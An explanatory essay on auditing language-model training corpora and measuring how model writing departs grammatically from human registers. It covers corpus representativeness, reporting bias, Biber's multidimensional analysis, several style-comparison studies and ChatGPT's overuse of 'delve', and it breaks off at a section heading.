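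The content farm consists of 1.4 million pages of scraped fragments about money, jobs and cryptocurrency. Its pages are long, so it supplies 12.3 percent of all the words. It hardly existed before 2022, but it made up 38.7 percent of the Slovak documents in the crawl from the sixth week of 2023. A single judge rated about a quarter of the sampled pages from the farm's hosts as acceptable, so actual junk from those hosts is probably nearer 4 percent of the corpus than 5. The samples were small, with 12 to 21 documents per rule.

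The same model, used without an agent, found more confirmed faults than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost. It was shown 300 documents whose language the cleaning software had been least sure of. Only the agent, however, measured how widespread each fault was.

The usual check for dispersion would also fail on the farm. Its pages are spread over 2,851 web addresses, and the software that removes near-duplicates found no two similar enough to remove. A phrase from the farm's templates would look like a habit shared by thousands of Slovak websites, though it probably comes from one operation. Counting authors would solve the problem, but web pages often don't name their authors.

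### When a skewed corpus is an error

Linguists have long worried about corpora that give a false picture of a language. Douglas Biber gave an influential account of the problem in *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993), part of which appears in *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance*, a teaching text from Lancaster University. In his account, a corpus is representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variation in a population of texts. Size matters less than people think. The compiler has to decide which texts belong to the population and what kinds there are before deciding how to sample them.

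The Brown corpus was designed to represent the English texts published in the United States in 1961. Its compilers divided these texts into fifteen categories, such as press reports and mystery fiction, and picked texts at random within each, so that no category was missing. But they drew the texts from two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, so they could not include a book that neither library had bought. If those libraries bought few cheap thrillers, the corpus would understate how often American writers used the language of such books. Taking more texts from the same libraries would not correct this sampling bias.

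A more basic problem is that choosing texts by their wording fixes in advance the patterns a compiler means to discover. For this reason, *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling*, an earlier part of the same Lancaster text, advises compilers to choose by outside facts, such as where a text appeared. Filters for web text choose by the wording itself. C4's filters, for example, deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, so a linguist could not use C4 to study how often people online leave that mark out.

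C4 leaves out lines that don't end in punctuation, so it misrepresents how people write on the web. It does accurately represent the text a model trained on C4 learned from, which might help explain why the model punctuates so consistently. Restoring the missing lines would make the corpus more representative of web users, but it would no longer match the model's training data.

The Slovak content farm is a similar case. A linguist studying how Slovaks write should exclude it, but an auditor of a model trained on the corpus as it stands should count it, because about one word in eight would come from the farm's hosts. Šuppa and colleagues did not train a model to test whether those words would change how it writes.

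In a 1992 paper, the linguists Atkins, Clear and Ostler distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. A tabloid has few writers and many readers, so it makes up a much larger share of what a population reads than of what it writes. The three linguists wanted corpora of general language to include as much produced language as possible. A model's training text consists entirely of language the model received. It is also a complete record of that language, whereas nobody could collect everything a person has read and heard.

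This only holds if the auditor has the actual training text. Many developers keep theirs secret, so researchers search an open corpus that they think resembles it. They are then relying on a sample again, and a phrase missing from that sample, as "delve" seems to be missing from likely training text, may still have been in the text the model was trained on.

### How the mix of registers affects a model

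A skew in the training text matters only if it affects what the model learns. To test whether it does, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a large collection of English web pages that software had already sorted into nine main registers. The largest, informational description, which includes encyclopedias, had 695 billion tokens. Song lyrics and poems had 20 billion. The researchers trained a separate small model on each register and on three narrower or mixed categories, always for 100 billion tokens and with the same settings. They then gave all the models nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

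The model trained on the unsorted collection answered 45.7 percent of the questions correctly on average. The model trained on descriptions of things and people scored 45.2 percent, and those trained on how-to guides and on opinion pieces each scored 44.7. News did surprisingly badly at 41.8, and lyrics came last at 35.8. The best model, at 47.5 percent, was trained on a blend of how-to guides, descriptions and opinion pieces. Without the opinion pieces, the blend scored 46.6. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each set of texts, so a gap of a point or less could be luck, but the gap between lyrics and descriptions is too large for luck to explain.

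Scores on individual tests differed more. The how-to model beat nearly all the others on questions about handling physical objects but was among the worst on general knowledge. The model trained on stories and blogs did well on questions about social situations but barely better than guessing on hard science questions.

The register of the training text changed what these models could do. The experiment could show this, as a search of the text can't, because the models differed only in their training text. The tests provide much less evidence about norms. A model trained on news might have learned to put the main event in the first sentence and to attribute every quotation, but none of the nine tests would have measured this. Myntti and colleagues make the same point about lyrics, since no test involved writing a poem. The questions about social situations come closest to measuring norms,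 but even the models that improved most on that test gained only about three percentage points over the whole of training.

### From counts to exposure

Even with the complete training text, the number of times a phrase occurs in the files is not the number of times the model read it. Developers may use part of one source and go through another several times. If a phrase occurs cₛ times in source s, and the model goes through that source eₛ times, then

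exposure = Σ cₛ × eₛ

Suppose a phrase occurs 9,000 times in a collection of web pages and 1,000 times in an encyclopedia. A developer trains a model on a random half of the web pages once and on the whole encyclopedia three times. The phrase then occurs in training about 4,500 times from the web pages and 3,000 times from the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia contains 10 percent of the phrase's occurrences in the files but supplies about 40 percent of those in training.

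Developers choose how much of the training data comes from each source. According to Dodge and colleagues, 60 percent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from filtered web pages, 22 percent from a second web collection, 16 percent from books and 3 percent from Wikipedia. An auditor who had the files but not the percentages could easily misjudge how much of each source the model saw in training.

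Training also repeats text when a source is small. Myntti and colleagues had only 32 billion tokens of interviews and speeches, so training went through them about three times. Training for the lyrics model went through its 20 billion tokens about five times. They cite earlier experiments in which up to four passes did little harm to a model's overall performance. Those experiments don't show whether the third pass over a phrase strengthens a tendency as much as the first, so even a corrected count only estimates influence.

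Searching the whole training collection is most misleading about the last stages of training. Of the 4,611 billion tokens used for the OLMo model, only 1.6 billion, or about one in 2,900, belong to instruction tuning and the stages after it. These texts would barely show up in the results, yet they do much to shape how the model answers. An auditor should therefore count each stage separately.

Data for preference training needs even more care, because it often consists of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose "I'm just a machine" occurs in 500 rejected answers and 20 preferred ones. A plain search would find it 520 times, suggesting that the model learned to say it, even though the training mostly discouraged it.

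### What people don't bother to write

Even if the count matches the model's training text, what people write does not always match what they do. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme call this gap reporting bias. Some programs learn facts about the world from text by assuming that whatever people mention often is common. To test this assumption, Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in counts that Google had made from about a trillion words of web text around 2006.

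"Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000, "hugged" 610,000 and "blinked" 391,000. A program that treated these counts as the frequencies of the actions themselves would infer that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. Nearly everyone has a gallbladder, but phrases such as "my gallbladder" occurred only 17,000 times, while similar phrases about heads occurred 18.9 million times.

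Their figures on accidents are the most useful, because for these they could compare the text with records of real events. The last column here divides the mentions by the crashes:

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions on the web | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes in other countries and other years, so the ratios don't measure how much attention each American crash received. But no plausible correction would close such a large gap between cars and airplanes.

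Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why text leaves things out. First, people omit what their readers already know, so nobody writes that he paid for a book and then owned it. Second, people write about what interests them, which is why a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Sports pages and business papers leave out different things, so the mix of registers in a corpus also affects which parts of life are missing from it.

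A model might still learn some of what people leave unsaid. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested this in 2020 on models of that time, such as BERT and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than text counts did for things that are common but seldom mentioned. However, they overestimated very rare events, which made that part of the bias worse. Those models were tiny by present standards, so the result is a poor guide to a current model's estimates for murder and breathing. It does show that a model's estimates can be more or less accurate than the counts, so an auditor can't infer them from the training text.

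### Rules that show up when someone breaks them

In the same web counts, "was late" occurred 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. An auditor who inferred norms from frequencies would wrongly conclude that people are supposed to be late. Counting other wordings, such as "arrived promptly", might narrow the gap, which exists because people expect others to be on time and so seldom mention it when they are.

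The same must be true of many rules. People won't write about a colleague who returns their hello, but they may write a long post about one who walks past in silence. Counting replies and silences in such posts would suggest that silence is the custom.

But the post would also contain the complaint, which is better evidence than the count. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people often reveal what is normal when they report an exception. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses tend to break. They were interested in facts rather than rules, and these examples show only what people expect to happen, since it isn't wrong to lie awake. "Sorry I'm late" does show a rule, because the apology implies that the writer ought to have come earlier.

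This suggests that an auditor could look for injunctive norms in training text by collecting reports of people departing from the usual practice and counting how many come with an apology, an excuse or a reproach, rather than counting how often people follow the practice. Departures that are merely odd would serve as the comparison. For example, Gordon and Van Durme note that people mention a pencil's color when it is blue, because they expect pencils to be yellow. If reports of lateness come with apologies and mentions of blue pencils don't, the text contains evidence of a rule about punctuality but only of an expectation about pencil color.

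Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people rarely mention trivial things, even unusual ones, so the training text may not record breaches of small rules. The people who complain may also be a minority with strong views, and without authors' names it is hard to tell whether many people complained or a few complained repeatedly.

Reproaches may also appear in a different register from the behavior they concern. The rule against insults in research papers doesn't appear in the papers themselves, but it might appear in a journal's code of conduct or a blog post about a rude reviewer. An auditor who searched only peer-reviewed papers would find many examples of people obeying the rule but hardly any mention of it.

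The word list used to filter C4 deleted pages that contained a slur, including pages that quoted it to explain why it was hurtful. A model trained on C4 alone could therefore have learned why people object to the word only from pages that discussed it without spelling it out.

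## Comparing the grammar of model output with human registers

An auditor can examine a model's output to find out what it did learn from its training text. Phrase counts are of limited use for this because most phrases depend on the subject. A model's news story about a flood and a reporter's story about an election will share few phrases, even if the model writes exactly as a reporter would. Grammar depends less on the subject. Both stories need verbs in some tense, and both involve choices between wordings like "the council decided" and "the council's decision".

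Linguists have used grammatical choices to describe registers since the 1980s, and several groups have now applied their methods to language models. The results depend a good deal on whether the researchers showed the model a sample of the writing it was supposed to match.

### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 Douglas Biber, the linguist who later wrote about representative corpora, published a method called multidimensional analysis. It has five steps:

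1. A program counts 67 features in each text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and relative clauses, and converts the counts to rates per thousand words.
2. It standardizes each rate by subtracting the feature's average across the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much texts typically differ from the average. A standardized rate of 1 is one standard deviation above average.
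3. A statistical procedure called factor analysis looks for groups of features that rise and fall together across texts. For example, texts with many past-tense verbs also tend to have many third-person pronouns. Biber found six such groups, or dimensions, in a corpus of 23 registers.
4. For each text, the program adds up the standardized rates of the features that rise together, and subtracts those of the features that fall as the others rise. The result is the text's score on that dimension.
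5. The linguist looks at which features and registers lie at each end, works out what purpose they share, and names the dimension after it. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns occur together in stories, so Biber called their dimension narrative.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in a chat between friends | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
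| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Planned and compact |

Dimension 3 matters most for language models. A sports commentator can say "over there now" because the listeners are following the same match. The writer of an official document has to spell out who and what it refers to, because the reader does not share the writer's situation. Adverbs of time and place therefore raise a text's score on this dimension. Relative clauses, pairs joined by "and" (phrasal co-ordination) and nouns made from verbs or adjectives (nominalizations, such as "development" from "develop") lower it.

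Here is a shortened version of the calculation, with four features and invented figures for a town council's planning notice:

| Feature | Rate in the notice | Corpus average | Standard deviation | Standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place adverbs | 2 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Time adverbs | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Nominalizations | 35 | 20 | 10 | +1.5 |
| Phrasal co-ordination | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1.0 |

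Score = (−0.5 − 1.0) − (1.5 + 1.0) = −4.0

The notice is well towards the explicit end. The University of Bamberg's teaching page *Dimension scores* explains that features are standardized so that each has equal weight. Without standardizing, the 35 nominalizations would far outweigh the other three features.

According to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, Biber's counting program is not publicly available, though other researchers can rebuild it from his published rules. The groups discussed below used three different programs, so small differences between their results may come from the software.

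### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models the first half of a text and compared each model's continuation with the author's own second half. Their study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They began with 12,000 English texts, including research articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts, and kept about a thousand words of each.

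Six models wrote the continuations. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the other four were base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. The base models received only the text, while the tuned models also received an instruction to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction.

The table gives some of the results as rates per thousand tokens:

| Feature | Human authors | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o |
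|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 31.2 |
| Phrasal co-ordination | 6.1 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Passives that don't name the agent | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A present participial clause adds an action with an "-ing" verb. GPT-4o put two into one sentence about a wrestler: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." A human author uses about one such clause in 500 words, and GPT-4o uses four or five. The clauses are grammatical and few readers would notice any single one, so finding the excess requires counting them.

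The contrast between the two Llama models is more informative than the contrast with GPT-4o, because Meta made the tuned model by training the base model further. The base model used participial clauses at almost exactly the human rate, which it had apparently learned from its training text, but the tuned model no longer followed that rate. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the difference doesn't come only from the choice of training texts, and that instruction tuning pushed the model towards a dense, noun-heavy style. The larger models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

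This comparison has two problems. The tuned models received an instruction and the base models didn't, so part of the gap may come from the prompt. The fiction also came from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books that is probably in Llama's training data. If a base model had memorized how a novel continues, its output would look very human.

The researchers also discarded every text that any of the six models refused to continue or continued too briefly, which left 8,290 of the 12,000. Refusals are one of the few kinds of output that directly suggest a rule, so if the models mostly refused obscene or violent passages, the comparison left out the texts where a norm was easiest to see.

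Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell each model's texts from human ones by their grammar. A simple classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, was right more than 90 percent of the time for the tuned models but only about 75 percent for the base models. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, was right about 93 percent of the time even for the base models. The base models therefore used many features about as often as people do, but combined them differently within a text.

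Some of this may be due to repetition. The smaller base model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human authors, largely because it wrote the name 308 times in a single document. An average over the whole corpus would not show that one document accounted for so many of the uses, just as keyness does not show when only one author uses a word.

### Sixteen models in English and Czech

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with more models and a second language. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, some with several settings. The English texts came from BE21, a collection of recent British writing modelled on the Brown corpus, and the Czech texts came from Koditex, a comparable Czech collection. The researchers gave each model the first 500 words of a text to continue,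 then compared the continuation with the rest of the original.

They scored the texts on Biber's six dimensions for English and on eight dimensions for Czech, which Cvrček and other linguists had derived from 137 features of that language. For each dimension d, a model's score is

b(d) = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / SE(d)

where SE(d) is the standard error of the differences between the first and second parts of the human texts. The reason for dividing is that human authors don't keep to one style either. In the English corpus, the second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational on dimension 1 than the first parts. To get one number per model, the researchers treat the scores on all dimensions as the sides of a box and compute the length of its diagonal:

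B = √(b(1)² + b(2)² + … )

A model that matched human authors perfectly on average would get a B of zero.

In English, most models wrote more informational and less abstract prose than the human authors. The most consistent change was on dimension 3, where all the models moved towards explicit reference, many by a large amount. The models differed little from the human authors in how narrative their texts were.

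One of the English texts is a memoir whose author recalls that she used to say "Hope so!" as a kind of apology in advance. A Llama model continued it in the same halting, confiding voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

The rates from Reinhart and colleagues may help explain the shift towards explicit reference. GPT-4o used about twice as many nominalizations and phrasal co-ordinations as people, but fewer relative clauses with "who" and "which". All three features lower the score on dimension 3, and they normally occur together in official documents, so GPT-4o adopted only part of that style. A dimension score can't show this, because it adds the features together.

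Base models did well here too. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to human writing in English. It was about as far from the human texts as the two parts of those texts were from each other. The oldest model, OpenAI's davinci-002, is also a base model, and it did especially well on dimension 3, where most others failed. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its output for them had nearly identical scores whatever the original was like.

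A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complicates the simple contrast between base and tuned models. OpenAI had instruction-tuned it, but it continued a text without an instruction. When it chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it matched human style very well, so tuning had evidently not removed its ability to continue a text in the author's style. When it always chose the most probable token, it ranked second to last. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of this randomness setting across all the models, but its effect on this one was very large.

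They also tested the effect of a system prompt, the instructions a company puts before a user's conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo continued the texts once with a short request to keep the same manner and style, and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023. With the long prompt, its English style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own with the short request, and it fell nearly to the bottom of the ranking. The weights were the same both times, so the change can't have come from training.

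However, the long prompt didn't ask for a continuation, so the researchers had to add that request after each text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), their description of the corpora, reports that placing the request before the text led to many refusals. The two conditions therefore differed in the position and wording of the request as well as in prompt length, and any of these differences could have affected the style.

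### A score that grows with the sample

Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech result, a B of nearly 40. Even the worst models in English scored only a little higher. Milička and colleagues conclude that models imitate style much less well in Czech than in English. This is plausible, since Czech makes up a tiny part of most training data, but the Czech and English scores are not on the same scale.

The problem is the standard error. It measures how precisely a sample pins down an average, so it shrinks as the sample grows:

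SE = standard deviation / √n

Suppose a model's texts differ from the human ones by 2 points on average, and the differences between the two parts of the human texts have a standard deviation of 5. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.22 and the model's score is about 9. With 5,000 texts, the standard error is 0.07 and the score is about 28. The score roughly triples even though the model's writing hasn't changed. Log-likelihood scores in keyword lists also rise with sample size.

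The English corpus has 500 texts and the Czech one has 676. If a model's output differed from human style by the same number of standard deviations in both languages, its Czech score would be √(676/500), or about 1.16, times its English score because the Czech sample is larger.

The number of dimensions also matters, because the diagonal of a box gets longer with every side. With equal scores on every dimension, going from six dimensions to eight multiplies B by √(8/6), or about 1.15. Together, the two effects come to

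√(676/500) × √(8/6) ≈ 1.34

A Czech score of 40 therefore corresponds to an English score of about 30. The best Czech model would no longer match the worst English ones.

Other differences are harder to correct for. The Czech reference texts vary in length, and counts from short texts are noisier, which would increase the standard error and make the Czech scores too low. Some models wrote no usable Czech, so they are missing from the Czech ranking. One of them is the Llama base model that came first in English, so the best scores in the two languages come from different models. The dimensions don't correspond either. For example, Czech has one for how often a text addresses its reader, and English has one for persuasion.

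The models probably imitate Czech less well than English, since several couldn't write it and some of the others missed the human style on all eight dimensions. But the scores don't show how much worse they are. Dividing by the standard deviation instead, and averaging over dimensions, would give figures that don't depend on the number of texts or dimensions. In those units, a score of 40 is about 0.54 standard deviations per dimension in Czech and 0.73 in English. Even then, it would be better to compare the same model in both languages.

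Another limitation is that the score compares only averages. A model that wrote every text at the human average, whether it was continuing a love story or a tax guide, could get a perfect score of zero. Milička and colleagues recognize that text more uniform than human writing would also be a failure, and they plot individual texts to look for it, but their formula can't detect it.

### Describing the situation instead

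In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object to continuation tests in general because a model given 500 words of a register only has to continue the patterns in them. A person who asks a chatbot for a news story usually supplies no such sample. Nieth and colleagues therefore described the writing situation in the prompt and let the model work out how people write in it.

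They chose five registers and took the details for each prompt from a real text:

| Register | Human texts | What the prompt supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of everyday British speech | Speakers, setting and topics |
| Academic writing | Introductions to papers from the ACL conference | Title and abstract |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline |
| Stories | Posts from an online writing forum | The forum user's story idea |
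| News | BBC articles | A one-sentence summary |

Seven open, instruction-tuned models wrote texts of about 400 words from these prompts. They were two sizes each of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and one size of Apertus, whose developers also publish its training data. All the human texts predate the release of ChatGPT, so that no chatbot could have written them.

The researchers counted 67 of Biber's features in each text, which turns the text into a point in a space with 67 axes. They then measured how far the cloud of human texts was from the cloud of model texts with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from the similarity k of two texts, which is 1 if their grammar is identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

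k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the texts and σ determines how quickly the similarity falls. The discrepancy between m human texts and n model texts is

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The measure is the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the model texts, minus twice the average similarity between human and model texts. If the two sets of texts have the same distribution, a human text is on average as similar to a model text as to another human text, and the terms cancel to zero.

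MMD² can show a difference between groups of texts even when their averages are equal. Suppose there is one feature, σ is 1, two human texts have standardized rates of −1 and +1, and two model texts both have a rate of 0. Both groups average 0, but the average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts (counting each text's similarity to itself), 1 among the model texts and 0.61 between the groups. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, which is above zero because the model texts are more alike than the human texts.

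Nieth and colleagues repeatedly compared two separate samples of 600 human texts to find out how large a discrepancy could arise by chance. The upper end of the 95 percent range was about 0.0025 in every register, and all seven models had larger discrepancies than this in all five registers. The Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in academic writing and instructions. Larger models were not reliably closer than smaller ones.

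Showing the models one, two or three human texts from the same register but on other topics sometimes helped. The smaller Llama model improved greatly on stories and news. In most other cases the effect was small, and no model reached the human range. Rewording the prompts for conversation changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

The human range depends on the sample size, much as Milička's score does. Two samples from the same population resemble each other more as they grow, so with 1,200 texts per sample the upper limit of the range would be roughly half as high. Being "many times" further away than the human limit is therefore a poor measure of how different a model's writing is. The MMD itself, at least when it is large, stays about the same as the sample grows, so it is better for comparing models.

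Comparing registers is riskier. Nieth and colleagues found conversation harder for the models than wikiHow articles, relative to the human range, but they standardized the features separately for each register. People in conversation almost never say "the manner in which", so a model that uses such a phrase occasionally is many standard deviations from the human average. A few rare features like this one may explain part of the gap in conversation.

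The prompts may also have widened the gap. The human conversation texts are transcripts of recorded speech, while the prompt asked for a written conversation. A person given that task might produce something closer to a scene from a play. The researchers also started every answer in the main experiment with "Certainly, here is my answer:", a typical chatbot opening that may have encouraged chatbot-like text in the rest of the answer. The rankings were stable across alternative prompts, but one of those prompts only changed the first word to "Sure", so this stability doesn't show whether the opening had an effect.

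The experiment mainly lacks a group of people who did the same task. A journalist given only a one-sentence summary and allowed to make up the rest might not write like the BBC either. The stories come closest to a fair comparison, because the forum's users wrote them in response to the same ideas, and the models exceeded the human range there too.

### Less variety than human writing

Nieth and colleagues also measured variety directly by adding up the variances of all the standardized features. The total for human texts is about 67, since each feature has a variance of 1. The models' totals tended to be lower in academic writing, instructions, stories and news, although Apertus and the smaller Llama model were within the human range in academic writing.

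In conversation, the models varied more than people did. Rare features may explain this. If a feature's rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 among people and 0.5 for a model, that feature alone adds 25 to the model's total. A few such features could hide a loss of variety in all the others.

It is also unclear how much variety to expect from a model. Hundreds of people wrote the human texts, while each model is in effect one author. A single reporter's stories would presumably also vary less than those of the whole BBC. To test whether models are unusually monotonous, researchers would have to compare a model's 600 texts with 600 texts by one person. However, the comparison with many authors is relevant to a reader who gets much of her text from one model, because for her that model has replaced many authors.

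*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) provides further evidence that variety is shrinking. It compares two generations of models with *New York Times* articles from two periods. The newspaper's writing changed little between the periods, but the newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of sentence structures, and especially of words, than the older models, which were not instruction-tuned. The two generations differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that tuning caused the narrowing.

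In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), human authors also used a wider range of words and phrases than models. In the paper's larger collection, models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human texts.

For an auditor interested in norms, the spread matters as much as the average. Suppose human news stories have anywhere from 10 to 40 nominalizations per thousand words, with an average of 25, while a model's stories all have between 24 and 26. The model matches the average, but someone who learned to write news from its output would think reporters customarily stay within that narrow range, when they have much more freedom. CorpusStudio keeps rare section titles visible for much the same reason.

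The loss may also be spreading to human writing, or at least to text presumed to be human. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in the linguistic complexity of texts on several online platforms dropped sharply after the launch of ChatGPT and declined further as use of the models grew. The timing alone doesn't prove that the models caused the decline, but texts also became more uniform in experiments where models polished or rephrased human writing. An auditor who used recent web text as the human reference would therefore compare models partly with their own output, and would overestimate how closely they match human writing.

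### Ability and default

A continuation test measures whether a model can write in a register, while a description test measures how it writes by default, when it has no example to follow. A solicitor who writes formal letters all day might be able to write casually, and finish a friend's half-written text message so well that nobody can tell where the friend stopped. But if someone asks her to write a message inviting a friend to lunch, she may still begin "Further to our recent conversation", because she writes formally unless an example prompts her to do otherwise.

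Continuing a sample therefore tests whether a model can match a register, and a bare description tests what it does when left to itself. Users mostly meet the default. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned from text needs the test of ability, because a poor default doesn't show that the model never learned the pattern. The combination of results is more informative than either one:

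| Base model, given a sample | Tuned model, given a sample | Tuned model, given a description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Departs | The model can write this way but has another default |
| Matches | Departs | Departs | Later training weakened or overrode the pattern |
| Departs | Departs | Departs | The model may never have learned the pattern |

None of these researchers ran all three tests on one model, but together they cover participial clauses fairly well. When the larger Llama 3 base model continued human texts, it used these clauses at the human rate. Its tuned version used 2.6 times as many, even with a sample to follow. Later tuned versions of Llama, given only descriptions, also used more than people did in all five registers. Since the base model had learned the human rate, later training probably caused the excess.

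The question remains open for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. It also remains open for Czech because Milička and colleagues found no base model that worked properly in the language. They therefore couldn't tell whether the tuned models had lost the ability to reproduce Czech registers or never had it.

A pattern that later training has overridden may still be recoverable. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed much closer to the human authors with a short prompt than with ChatGPT's long one, so its results with the long prompt understated what it could still do. Before concluding that a model can't match a register, an auditor should try several prompts and settings and give the model plenty of text to imitate.

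A writing sample doesn't always help, even with newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes a test in which six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people. When the researchers plotted the reviews by style, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Some models varied their style more than others, but all remained recognizable.

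These styles seem to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's size. Reinhart's classifier mostly confused larger and smaller versions of the same model, and Nieth and colleagues found that models of one family resemble each other. Milička and colleagues found no such resemblance among models from the same company, but the models they compared often came from different generations, which a company may have trained differently.

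A tuned model's default style may follow the norms for a chatbot's situation. A chatbot answers questions from strangers who share no surroundings with it, and Biber's account would predict explicit, informational prose there. That style may be right for explaining a tax form, but the models also use it in memoirs and conversations, where it departs from how people write and speak.

Tuning may still have replaced one standard with another, so that a tuned model rates dense, impersonal prose as better writing rather than just producing it by default. Editing provides evidence on this because the model can either keep the existing wording or change it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models revised people's argumentative essays. Even when asked to make minimal edits, they cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.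 When people revised essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

A human editor who was asked to change as little as possible and still removed half of an author's pronouns would seem to think the pronouns were a fault. A model may remove them for the same reason, or because it rewrites every sentence in its usual style regardless of instructions. Asking the model to grade pairs of essays that differ only in how often the author says "I" would help distinguish these explanations. Equal grades would suggest that the model removes pronouns out of habit rather than because it considers them a fault.

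## Why chatbots overuse "delve": tracing a pattern to a training stage

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that later training changed how the model writes, but later training has several stages that use different data. The best-known attempt to find which stage caused a habit concerns single words, especially "delve", which by early 2024 many readers already took as a sign of ChatGPT's writing.

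### Finding 21 overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, for words that had suddenly become popular. They had 26.7 million abstracts and worked in three steps:

1. They compared each word's rate in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, with its rate in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common.
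2. They went through the words with the largest percentage increases and removed those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". They stopped when they had 50 words whose rise they could not explain.
3. They checked which of the 50 ChatGPT overuses. For this they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each one, and then had it write a new abstract from the summary. They compared the resulting 9,953 abstracts with the originals.

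The last step removed words such as "mash", whose tenfold rise probably reflects the new name liver specialists gave a disease in 2023. Twenty-one words remained. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. Few technical terms could be on the list, because each ChatGPT abstract described the same research as a human one.

### Checking likely training text

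If ChatGPT had simply copied the frequencies in its training text, the 21 words should be common there. OpenAI has not released that text, so Juzek and Ward checked four collections that probably resemble parts of it. These are some of their rates per million words:

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | PubMed abstracts | Preprint abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
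| intricate | 163.0 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

ChatGPT used "delves" 57 times as often as even the preprints did. Juzek and Ward conclude that ChatGPT's rates far exceed those in all four collections. That is true of most of the words, but not of the last two in the table. News writers use "boasts" more often than ChatGPT does, so ChatGPT may have carried that word from news into another register. "Delves" has no apparent source of this kind.

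The habit also changes between versions of ChatGPT. Given the same summaries and a slightly different prompt, GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words but used "underscores" 1,049 times. Ordinary web text seems unlikely to have changed enough between the two models to explain this.

### The rival explanations

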